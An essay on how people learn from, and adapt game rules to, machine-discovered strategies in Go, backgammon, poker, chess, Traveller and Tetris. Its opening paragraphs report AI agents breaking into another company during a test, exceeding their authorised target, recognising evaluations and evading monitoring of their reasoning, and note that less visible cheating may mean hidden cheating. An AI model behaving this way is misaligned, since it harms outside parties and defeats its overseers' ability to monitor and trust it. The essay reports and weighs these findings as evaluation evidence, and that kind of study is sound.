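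After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its next major model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is encouraging, but it is a single test by the company that was selling the model.

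A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two successors to GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as it did on most tests of this kind. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

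METR had raised this concern when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's open cheating reassured METR in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR wrote that if a later model cheated much less, it might have learned either to follow the rules or to avoid detection, and that outside testers could not tell which without much deeper access to the company's systems.

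## How players learn from a machine's strategies

Perhaps a machine's discovery counts as a real strategy if people can learn it and play better as a result. AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, made Go professionals reconsider where to play a shoulder hit, but chess players learn nothing from an agent that wins by editing the file that stores the position.

This test is too broad on its own, because people can learn exploits too. Speedrunners teach each other glitches, and Kellin Pelrine learned his winning method against KataGo from a program that played Go like a beginner. But when people use an idea to beat other strong players at a real board, its success can't depend on a software fault, a computer's speed or one program's blind spot. Go provides the best evidence, because records of professional games cover decades and programs stronger than any human became available quite suddenly.

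### Seventy-one years of professional moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after both. The quality of the human move was

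100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 97.

The researchers measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that made its sequence different from every earlier game in the collection, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50.

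The quality of human play in Go stayed almost level for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Novelty had been gradually declining, as one would expect, because a new game takes more moves to differ from all earlier ones as more games are recorded. After 2016, novelty rose sharply.

The link between novelty and better play is weaker than the study's title suggests. Familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points after the programs arrived, and novel moves by about 1.11. But novel moves had been about 0.61 points worse than familiar ones, and they were still about 0.09 points worse afterwards. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that novel moves contributed more to decision quality than known ones after the programs arrived, which could wrongly suggest that they were better moves.

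By this measure, each game also has only one novel move. That move's extra improvement of about half a point adds less than 0.01 points to the average over 60 moves, so nearly all the direct gain came from other moves. Novelty may have helped indirectly, by leading players into positions where they had to think for themselves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

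### Were the moves really better?

Using KataGo to score professionals' play is a problem because they also learn from it. If they copied one of its mistakes, their scores would go up.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared the first 30 moves in each of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019 with the choices of the program Leela Zero. Before February 2017, when the first superhuman program became publicly available, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, this loss fell by about 0.76 points, or 31%. Players also made a third fewer serious errors, meaning moves that lowered their chance of winning by at least 10 points.

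Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. Some of that rise might have happened anyway as young players gained experience, and adjusting for other differences reduces the estimate to 2.4 percentage points. Even the smaller figure is good evidence that the moves were better, because winning a game does not depend on a program's evaluation of the moves.

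No group of professionals lacked access to the programs, so other causes are hard to rule out, but two comparisons help. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the best professionals, produced no improvement, so extra practice against a computer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

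In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a blogger and competitive Go player, disagrees and thinks Shin and colleagues' data show only a minimal effect on human performance. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as minimal. An improvement of 0.76 points on each of a player's first 15 moves comes to about 11 points if the gains simply add up. That would give the player a considerable advantage, a 61% chance of beating an equally gifted player from 2015 instead of an even one. However, the benefit was largest in the opening. Younger players' extra improvement was 0.20 points a move over the first 30 moves, but 0.05 over the first 180.

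### A misread graph

Karlsson originally claimed in an essay that within a few years the weakest professionals were playing better than the strongest had before AI. He had misread Shin and colleagues' graph, taking the bands around the line for the range from the worst player to the best when they show the uncertainty in each year's average. He added a correction after the writer Gwern pointed this out.

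The uncertainty in an average can be much smaller than the spread among individual players, as an invented example shows. Suppose each year's data cover 400 professionals, whose personal averages have a standard deviation of one point, and the overall average later rises by 0.6 points. The 95% band around each overall average extends about 0.1 points either way, so the bands before and after the rise are far apart. Yet a professional picked at random from the later group would outscore one from the earlier group only about two times in three.

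Karlsson also writes that about 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from AI and 60% from other moves. Shin and colleagues do not divide the improvement this way. They report that 40% of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice.

### Learning or memorising

Shin and colleagues found evidence that professionals did more than memorise KataGo's moves. When they excluded the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's, the quality of the rest still rose by a similar amount. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier recorded game. It rose as well for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

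The researchers tested novelty in a similar way. Because the collection contained no games between programs, a move that programs had already played might look like a human invention. They therefore added 600,000 moves from such games, dated just before the programs arrived, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that memorising explains everything, but each is consistent with some memorising. After the moves matching KataGo's first choice were removed, the sample could still include memorised moves that were KataGo's second choice or an older program's first choice. The 600,000 added moves amount to about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each, a small part of what professionals could have seen while studying. Choi and colleagues also found that players chose the program's top move more often after 2017, so imitation played some part.

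The test of later moves has another weakness. Professionals memorise corner sequences, and these can occur even when the position on the whole board is new. A player on move 40 of such a game may therefore still be following a memorised line.

### Fifty-three moves against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, an advantage worth about 18 points. He lost the first game after KataGo played an unfamiliar opening move.

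In the second game, KataGo invaded a corner at its 3-3 point. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes how Shin Jin-seo steered play into a long corner sequence that professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". After 53 moves, the sequence had settled about a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less space to catch up. In Lantz's interview *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that KataGo played as if the fight would be too complicated for its opponent, who had already memorised the answers from KataGo.

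Memory helped Shin Jin-seo win the game, but so did a later move that cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and started a fight, which he won. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he also won the third game, by 11.5 points.

According to Morse, the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of casual games against professionals with the same handicap. Someone with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three less than 3% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain Shin Jin-seo's result. But the casual games were faster, and Morse says the organisers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. Shin said he could not be confident of beating it consistently.

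Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought that even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of learning from AI. Nobody can test that, but in the second game a person clearly used a machine's discovery to beat a machine of the same kind.

### What players dropped, kept and invented

The four researchers who studied move quality also studied corner openings in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 (*The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025). They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and counted how often professionals used each pattern.

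The five most popular corner patterns from before 2017 quickly became rare. Professionals had already been using one of the five that replaced them, but the other four had hardly appeared before. The new most popular pattern went from almost nothing to 18.7% of all patterns. The new patterns were also fairer to both sides by the programs' estimates, as standard corner sequences are meant to be.

The same study found a large loss of variety. One of its measures adds up the squares of the patterns' shares:

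H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If 200 patterns were equally common, each would have a share of 0.005, and H would be 200 × 0.005² = 0.005. With 20 equally common patterns, H would be 0.05. H actually rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, as if professionals had gone from choosing among 200 patterns to choosing among 20.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
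| Sum of squared shares, H | About 0.005 | About 0.05 |
| Share of 2021's ten leading patterns, top tenth of players | 4.0% (2003) | 66.8% (2021) |
| Share of 2021's ten leading patterns, bottom tenth of players | 2.5% (2003) | 52.6% (2021) |

The strongest professionals converged the most. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs' moves come without explanations, so players need great skill to understand why a pattern works and how to continue afterwards. That is plausible, but leading players may also spend more time studying with the programs or have more to gain from a small edge. In the team's other study, move quality improved slightly more among the weakest professionals than among the strongest, who had fewer errors to correct.

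These results are compatible with the rise in novelty, because the two studies measure different things. If professionals used only ten corner patterns, they could still fill the four corners in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 ways, without counting differences in order. Many games could therefore be new as a whole even if their corners looked much the same.

Hong Soon-man, a professor at Yonsei University, built an index of historical novelty in Go that runs from 0 to 1. According to *Ten Years After the AlphaGo Shock* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Dong-Ilbo, the index was in the 0.3 range in 2015 and rose to nearly 0.6 after AlphaGo. Variety fell again from about 2019, when KataGo became available and professionals began studying with it in earnest. AlphaGo may have encouraged players to experiment, whereas they could consult KataGo about every move, which gave them more reason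 to settle on its answers.

### Training by imitation

*AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, Michelle Kim's February 2026 report from Seoul for MIT Technology Review, describes professionals who train by trying to reproduce AI's moves as closely as possible, even when they do not understand them, instead of inventing their own. Kim also found that openings have converged across the profession, according to AI Productivity's summary, *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*.

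Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* repeats another figure from the article, that Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI's choices more than 37% of the time. Without a comparison, this figure is weak evidence of copying. In Shin and colleagues' collection, about 40% of professional moves matched KataGo's, and most of the years it covers came before anyone could copy KataGo. The two figures may cover different stages of the game, and some positions have only one sensible move.

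Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, regrets that players now copy AI's moves. In an extract from the article that towforce (2026) posted on a chess forum, Lee says he learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is not art. Kim Ji-seok, a professional with more than 1,000 wins, told Dong-A Ilbo that players had always imitated the openings of the best players. He thinks they now just imitate AI instead, and that openings are richer because AI suggests a wider range of moves.

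The count of corner patterns is evidence against Kim Ji-seok's view, since players also imitated before 2017 but used far more patterns. But the count may miss some of what he means. Morse thinks the main lesson of AI was that a player can abandon almost any standard sequence partway through if a move elsewhere is worth more. When a player does this, the two sides stop alternating moves in that corner, and Choi and colleagues excluded such cases. Their study therefore shows that players complete fewer kinds of pattern, but it doesn't measure how inventively they interrupt them.

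Variety may also have moved to later in the game. Professionals now spend less time on opening patterns and more on the positions that follow, where preparation helps less. An official at the Korea Baduk Association told Segye Ilbo, in *Professionals' Study Groups Wither*, that fights in the centre have become more common, often starting where players can no longer follow AI's line.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, since professionals play better without patterns that give one side a worse game. The more serious problem is that players who all learn from one program may share its mistakes. Outside China, most train with KataGo, which misjudged rings of stones for years. If nobody plays the alternatives, the program's mistakes about them go unnoticed. AlphaGo Zero's developers similarly added random noise to its search so that it would try moves it might otherwise overlook.

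### Opening moves in backgammon

No other game has comparable measurements, so the evidence comes mostly from changes in how strong players play and what they say about those changes. Backgammon players were among the first to change. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned the game mainly by playing against itself.

When an opening roll was a 1 with a 2, 4 or 5, experts had usually played the 1 by "slotting", which means moving a single piece to a valuable point in the hope of securing it with a second piece next turn. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls would hit the single piece and send it back to the start. TD-Gammon preferred to play the 1 with one of the two pieces farthest from home, which risks much less.

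Players could check this advice without trusting the program's judgment. They could play out the position after each move many times, by hand or by computer, and see which move won more often. These trials supported the program's advice, and tournament players largely gave up slotting. They may have gone slightly too far, since later, stronger programs rate the two moves about equal when the roll is 2-1.

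Slotting had been standard among experts for years, as had the old corner patterns in Go. So a strategy's popularity among experts is only modest evidence that it is sound, and this must also be true of strategies that come from machines. Trials against good alternatives, or a record of wins over strong opponents, are better evidence.

### Solvers and overbets

Poker players study with solvers, programs that calculate an approximate equilibrium for a simplified hand. The user enters the cards each player might hold, the size of the pot and the bets the players may make. The solver then works out how often a player should bet, call or fold with each set of cards. PioSOLVER, one of the best-known, went on sale in 2015.

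Dharna and colleagues write that overbets were not part of top-level play when Libratus beat professionals with them in 2017. They are now common in high-stakes games. Libratus deserves some of the credit, but solvers also recommended very large bets when users included them as options, so it is hard to say which had more influence. Since Libratus and the solvers both favored these bets, the strategy is not a quirk of one program.

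Nobody can learn a solver's full output. The first three shared cards alone can come in 22,100 combinations, or 1,755 if those that differ only in which suits appear are counted as one, and the solver gives separate frequencies for every hand on each. Players therefore look for reasons they can apply more widely, such as that an overbet suits a player who can hold nearly unbeatable hands when the opponent can't. They then use a simpler strategy with fewer bet sizes, which is slightly weaker than the solver's but which a person can carry out at the table.

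### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess players had learned from computers long before AlphaZero. Choi and colleagues compare their results with a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, who used the fact that Western European players could buy chess computers from 1977 but Soviet players could not until 1989. Players weaker than the machines improved, apparently because the computers replaced scarce human training partners. Those early machines were too weak to teach the best players anything new.

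After DeepMind published AlphaZero's chess games, grandmasters paid particular attention to its habits of pushing the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king and of giving up material for lasting pressure. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said it had influenced his own play. But chess professionals had already been studying with superhuman engines for years, and other engines soon adopted neural networks. The record of chess play has no sharp change like the one in Go, so AlphaZero's own effect is hard to separate from that of other engines.

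Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere tested the effect directly, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, then see whether grandmasters could learn them. The method had several steps:

1. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. They treated each such direction as a possible concept.
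2. They trained another network on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if this helped the second network choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions.
3. They discarded concepts that they could easily reconstruct from the patterns in human games.
4. They gave four leading grandmasters positions based on the remaining concepts, showed them what AlphaZero would have played, and then tested them on further positions.

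All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final test than in the first. This is encouraging because they learned from examples instead of a written explanation. But four people are too few to show how large the effect is, and finding AlphaZero's move in a puzzle is easier than recognising during a game that the idea applies. The experiment also used only ideas that a machine could learn from examples, so it does not show that most of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught.

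### Why some strategies are easier to learn

Knowing the reason for a move helps a player apply the idea in different positions. A backgammon player who knows that slotting fails because 15 of the opponent's rolls would hit can work out what to do when the opponent's pieces are elsewhere. A program's win rate does not give the reason, but players can often find one by testing more moves against the program. A strong amateur who commented on Karlsson's essay describes playing the reply that seems to refute a suggested move, seeing how the program responds, and learning which nearby stone makes the suggestion work. Players could not do this with the published records of AlphaGo's games. Karlsson notes that the improvement in Go began about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the time players could run Leela Zero themselves.

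Ryu Dong-wan, who trains about 30 young players in Seoul, says they need to understand the reason for a move instead of memorising it. Otherwise, he told the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun in *The Future of Korean Baduk in the AI Age*, they may be able to solve only problems they have seen before.

Some good moves may have no explanation short enough for a person to use. Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo calculated sequences at least as well as KataGo during their match, but judged less accurately which of several promising positions was best. A move that depends on such a judgment can be excellent even if nobody learns to find similar ones, so if players fail to learn from a machine's strategy, that does not show the strategy was an exploit.

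How often a situation comes up also affects how players learn from it. In backgammon, the opening roll is one of 15 equally likely pairs, so the three that used to call for slotting arise in a fifth of all games. Every game of Go has four corners. The exact position of Move 37, by contrast, will probably never occur again, but players could take from it the more general lesson that a shoulder hit on the fifth line can be good. With fewer chances to practise, they have to rely more on the reason behind the move.

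Finally, a learner has to accept the risk of mistakes. The long corner sequence that Shin Jin-seo used against KataGo is risky for most people because a single wrong move can ruin the position, and Morse says professionals still go wrong in it. Overbets carry a similar risk for a poker player who gets the mix of hands wrong. The Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra suspected that adopting all of Diplodocus's naval opening for Germany would improve his average results, but he adopted only part of it because he didn't want to risk throwing away good games.

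A higher average is also hard to notice over a few games. Suppose the risky opening wins 30% of the time and the usual one 25%. Someone who played each of them ten times would have only about an even chance of winning more games with the risky opening, compared with about 99% after 1,000 games with each. A person who plays Diplomacy for an evening at a time may never play enough games to notice the benefit.

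## When players and organisers change the rules

Go professionals responded to AlphaGo by changing how they played. If a discovery makes a game dull or endless, its organisers can change the rules instead. The organisers of an American war-game tournament did this in 1982, after a program called Eurisko helped design the winning fleet.

### Ninety-six slow ships

Trillion Credit Squadron is a war game set in the science-fiction world of Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet, following more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. The battles involve few tactical decisions, so the better fleet usually wins. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered fleets he had designed with Eurisko in the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982, and won both.

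Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program worked. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, threw out versions that broke the game's rules, and fought simulated battles between the designs. After each battle, it looked for general rules that would have favoured the winner, such as "more armour is better", and checked them against earlier battles. It used the surviving rules to guide its next changes. If fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the rules involved but gave them less weight, and tried a very different design.

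The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Almost all the other entrants brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had expected fleets like these. They had used linear programming, a method for finding the best combination of purchases within a budget, and the result was about twenty giant ships.

In a typical battle, Lenat had 4.8 times as many ships as his opponent. The first exchange of fire sank about 15 of Lenat's ships and about 5 of his opponent's, so each enemy ship was sinking about 14 times as many ships as each of his. After four exchanges, though, Lenat had 46 ships left and his opponent had one. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, Pete explains this with Lanchester's law, a classic model of combat. A larger fleet fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets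 to sink, so its strength grows with the square of its numbers. Lenat's larger fleet could therefore make up for a disadvantage of 4.8², or about 23, to 1 in what each ship could sink.

Other parts of the design relied on oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 99 would fall to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

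The strangest ship came from a simulation in which a lifeboat was the only survivor of its fleet and the enemy could not hit it. Lenat therefore included in his entry one tiny, very agile ship whose only role was to survive. If the main fleet was losing, it could withdraw for repairs while this ship faced the enemy, then start the battle again. In the final, Lenat explained the plan to his opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

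### How much of the design was Lenat's?

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%. He left the program running overnight, and each morning he removed rules that seemed wrong and rewarded those he liked. He said that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, but that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

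The percentages are only an impression, and the division of labour varied from one idea to another. In a companion paper, Lenat describes fighters that carried just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier ship, then threw it away. Eurisko found this design more or less by accident and did not identify it as valuable. One participant in Pete's discussion, who had read Lenat's article about the fleet, thought that Lenat himself came up with another idea, detachable fuel tanks.

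Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that the 1981 tournament was the first time he had played, so he was not drawing on his own experience as a player (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). But nearly all the evidence about the program's contribution comes from Lenat. According to white-flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a public archive of old Stanford files contains Eurisko and material related to Traveller, so other people can now check at least some of his account.

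People could also find the main idea without Eurisko. The fleet that came second in 1981 was similar to Lenat's, though less extreme.

### New rules and new loopholes

Doug Housman, who ran tournament play, drafted rule changes after the first season. The surviving file, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), dates from February of that year. He wrote that armoured "Rocks" had won tournaments, contrary to many people's expectations, and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon.

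| Problem in 1981 | Housman's proposal |
|---|---|
| Missiles weigh nothing and never run out | Give each launcher ten, and make ships carry any others as cargo |
| Some ships are impossible to hit | Let a lucky roll of the dice hit them |
| Some games run for hundreds of turns without a result | Limit the time for each turn and score the damage |
| Repairs are complicated and unrealistically fast | Remove them from tournaments |
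| Players use robot pilots to avoid the limit on pilots | Make the existing ban on robots more specific |

Several of these proposals would have hurt Lenat's fleet, but the draft doesn't mention him or Eurisko. The draft also deals with problems that had little to do with his quick victories, such as games that went on for 550 rounds. Eurisko was therefore probably not the only reason for the changes, although Lenat says the organisers wanted to eliminate what it had found.

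The draft does not establish which proposals the organisers adopted, but Lenat reports that they banned repairs and the self-transporting fighters, and made it slower to swap damaged ships for ones in reserve. His new fleet was the opposite of the old one, made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour, and it won again.

Lenat writes that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One of his new designs, when damaged, fired on itself and sank, because a damaged ship would have made the whole fleet less agile. Similarly, the walls that OpenAI's hide-and-seek researchers built gave their agents something new to exploit.

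Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament. He also said that they asked him not to come back and threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time. Lenat is the only source for these claims. But a draft of the rules was in his computer directory five months before the tournament, so he had some warning of what might change.

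### Chess wins that take too long

In chess, a player can claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. This fifty-move rule dates from a 1561 book and stops players from dragging out a game that nobody can win. People long believed that fifty moves were enough to win any winnable ending.

Early in the twentieth century, human analysts found chess endings that could be won but needed more than the fifty moves the rules allowed. In 1928 FIDE, the international chess federation, began to allow extra moves in certain endings. It allowed 132 moves for a rook and bishop against a rook, twice the 66 that people thought a win might need, though the real maximum is 59.

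Computers later settled such questions by building endgame databases. For a given set of pieces, the method works backwards:

1. The computer marks every position in which one side is checkmated as lost for that side.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
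4. It repeats the second and third steps until it can't mark any more positions. The remaining positions are draws.

Counting the repetitions also shows how long each win takes if both sides play perfectly. Unlike AlphaZero's estimates, these results are exact, because the database covers every possible arrangement of the pieces.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used this approach to find many endings that needed more than fifty moves. The winning moves often looked random, even to experts, and the positions rarely came up in real games. FIDE first tried to accommodate such discoveries by allowing 75 moves in six kinds of ending in 1989, including two bishops against a knight. But computers kept finding longer wins, and in 1992 FIDE returned to fifty moves for every ending.

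A list of exceptions was hard to maintain. By 2008, the record was a position in which the stronger side needs 517 moves just to capture a piece or reach a simpler winning ending. Under a rule that allowed for this, two people would play for days, and the stronger side usually wouldn't know how to win anyway.

In correspondence chess, where players have much more time, the international federation lets a player claim a win by citing the database once seven or fewer pieces remain, even if the win would take more than fifty moves. The same position can therefore be a win by correspondence and a draw over the board. Players call such a position a "cursed win".

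The federations disagreed about whether a game should last long enough for someone to play the moves in the databases, though neither saw anything wrong with the moves themselves. The rule can also turn a much simpler win into a draw. At the 2024 World Rapid Championship, Hikaru Nakamura was one move from giving checkmate when his opponent, Alexander Donchenko, correctly claimed a draw.

### Crashing Tetris

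The 1989 version of Tetris for the Nintendo Entertainment System has no ending. Blocks fall faster and faster until the player can't keep up. At the time of the first Classic Tetris World Championship in 2010, people assumed nobody could play past level 29, according to Guinness World Records' *First player to reach the killscreen in Tetris (NES)*. Players later developed quicker ways of pressing the buttons and went much further.

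In 2021, the developer Greg Cannon used a program called StackRabbit to explore levels of NES Tetris that people could not reach. Tom's Hardware reports that StackRabbit got to level 237 before the game crashed. But it was playing a version with altered scoring code, which affected when the crash happened. According to biggieblog's *Celebrating the first NES Tetris game crash*, this gave players some wrong ideas about the crash for a long time.

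The console's processor has no built-in way to multiply, so the game calculates points by repeated addition, as negative-seven's *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained* describes. A single line is worth 40 points times one more than the level number, so at level 100 the game adds 40 to the score 101 times. At very high levels, this takes so long that it can crash the game. Players expected the earliest crash to come from clearing a single line to enter level 155. A player who missed it would have later chances to crash the game, most of which worked only some of the time.

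Players used another automated tool to list the levels where the game could crash, then raced to reach them, according to GamerMatters' *NES Tetris Is Finally Beaten*. Willis Gibson, a 13-year-old who plays as Blue Scuti, was the first to crash the game, at level 157 on 21 December 2023. Players treated the crash as a victory over the game, and the chief executive of Tetris congratulated him, as Fortune (2024) reports.

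Two more players crashed the game at level 155 about two weeks later, according to biggieblog's *Looking Beyond the NES Tetris Game Crash*. People are still looking for faster ways to crash the game. In December 2025, janus's *Submission #10117* presented a run made with software tools that does it in just over 34 minutes. Janus had found that level 154 was high enough to cause the crash.

The Tetris crash is a program exploit, like the phantom rook. After StackRabbit showed that the game could crash, players decided to count crashing it as a win. The reaction was different from the one to the phantom rook because reaching the crash takes extreme skill and nobody loses a game because of it. The crash also gave players a goal, since Tetris had no final level.

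### Testing rules before people use them

Organisers often learn about a loophole when somebody wins with it. A machine that looks for winning strategies could find some loopholes earlier, while changing the rules is still easy. The designers of Trillion Credit Squadron used a computer for linear programming, but this method assumes that costs and benefits grow in proportion, so it was poorly suited to a rule under which two extra crew members could save a ship. Eurisko tried unusual designs in simulated battles, which is a better way to find such effects.

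Video-game developers can do something similar with their code. An agent rewarded for reaching new places will run into walls from every angle, and if it gets through one, the developers can repair the wall before players find the gap. Electronic Arts, for example, has trained agents to search its game worlds for faults. Language models can also look for faults by reading the code, which is how some found the planted bugs in the TextArena games. A developer would want such a model to report a bug rather than use it to win.

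These testers find surprising results, but someone still has to decide which ones are faults. A tester that discovered the unhittable lifeboat would report a very successful design, and the game's designers would have to decide whether to allow it.

Machines can also help to compare different rules. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes experiments that Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind ran with Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. They wanted to make draws less common in professional chess and memorised openings less important. They tried nine variants, each with a small rule change, such as banning castling or letting players capture their own pieces.

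AlphaZero learned each chess variant through self-play. The researchers could then compare how often each side won, how many games were drawn and how much each piece was worth. Some variants produced fewer draws than ordinary chess. People might need decades of tournaments to learn as much about a new rule, because they would first have to become good at the game.

The results are a less reliable guide to how people would play. Two copies of AlphaZero may draw a position that human players would often win or lose, and both copies may share a weakness, like KataGo's with rings of stones. Statistics also can't show whether people would enjoy a variant, so it was useful to have Kramnik look at the games.

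### Does a later ban show that someone cheated?

Lenat's plan for the lifeboat wasn't cheating, because the 1981 rules of the Traveller tournament allowed repairs. The organisers banned repairs after his first win, but they let the victory stand and made him an honorary admiral. People change rules for many reasons besides unfairness, including games that take too long. Similarly, a player who needed sixty moves to win a chess ending when FIDE allowed 75 had won properly, even though an opponent could claim a draw in the same ending a few years later.

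A new ban can be evidence that the play was legal before, since organisers have less reason to ban something that is already banned. But some new rules only clarify old ones. Housman's proposal about robot pilots was meant to strengthen an existing ban, so a player who used them in 1981 may well have broken the rules. In the 1887 baseball game, the umpire ruled against Reddy Mack's obstruction before anyone rewrote the rule. If that decision was right, it was because of what players could reasonably expect at the time, and the later rule change does little to support it.

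Traveller players still disagree about Lenat's first fleet. Its ships arrived with detachable fuel tanks and dropped them before fighting, so they might have been unable to leave afterwards. One participant in Pete's discussion says this violated "the principle, if not the letter" of the tournament's requirements. Another replies that the rules required a fleet to be able to travel a certain distance but did not mention a return trip, and that the organisers should have said so if they wanted one. Pete accepts the main fleet but thinks the lifeboat went too far, although he admits the rules probably allowed it.

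The written rules favour Lenat throughout this argument. His critics appeal to the purpose of the game, but the people involved had different purposes. Housman wanted more realistic battles that ended in a reasonable time. Lenat called his program's discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" but did not mind them, because he had entered the tournament to win, not to learn about naval warfare.

Players' acceptance explains the chess and Tetris cases better than the written rules or the designers' purpose. Correspondence players and FIDE had the same databases but adopted different rules, and Tetris players made a goal of something the game's programmers would have tried to prevent. But acceptance can change after a game is over. The lifeboat was new to Lenat's opponent in the final, and he had only the 1981 rules to go by when he decided to surrender.
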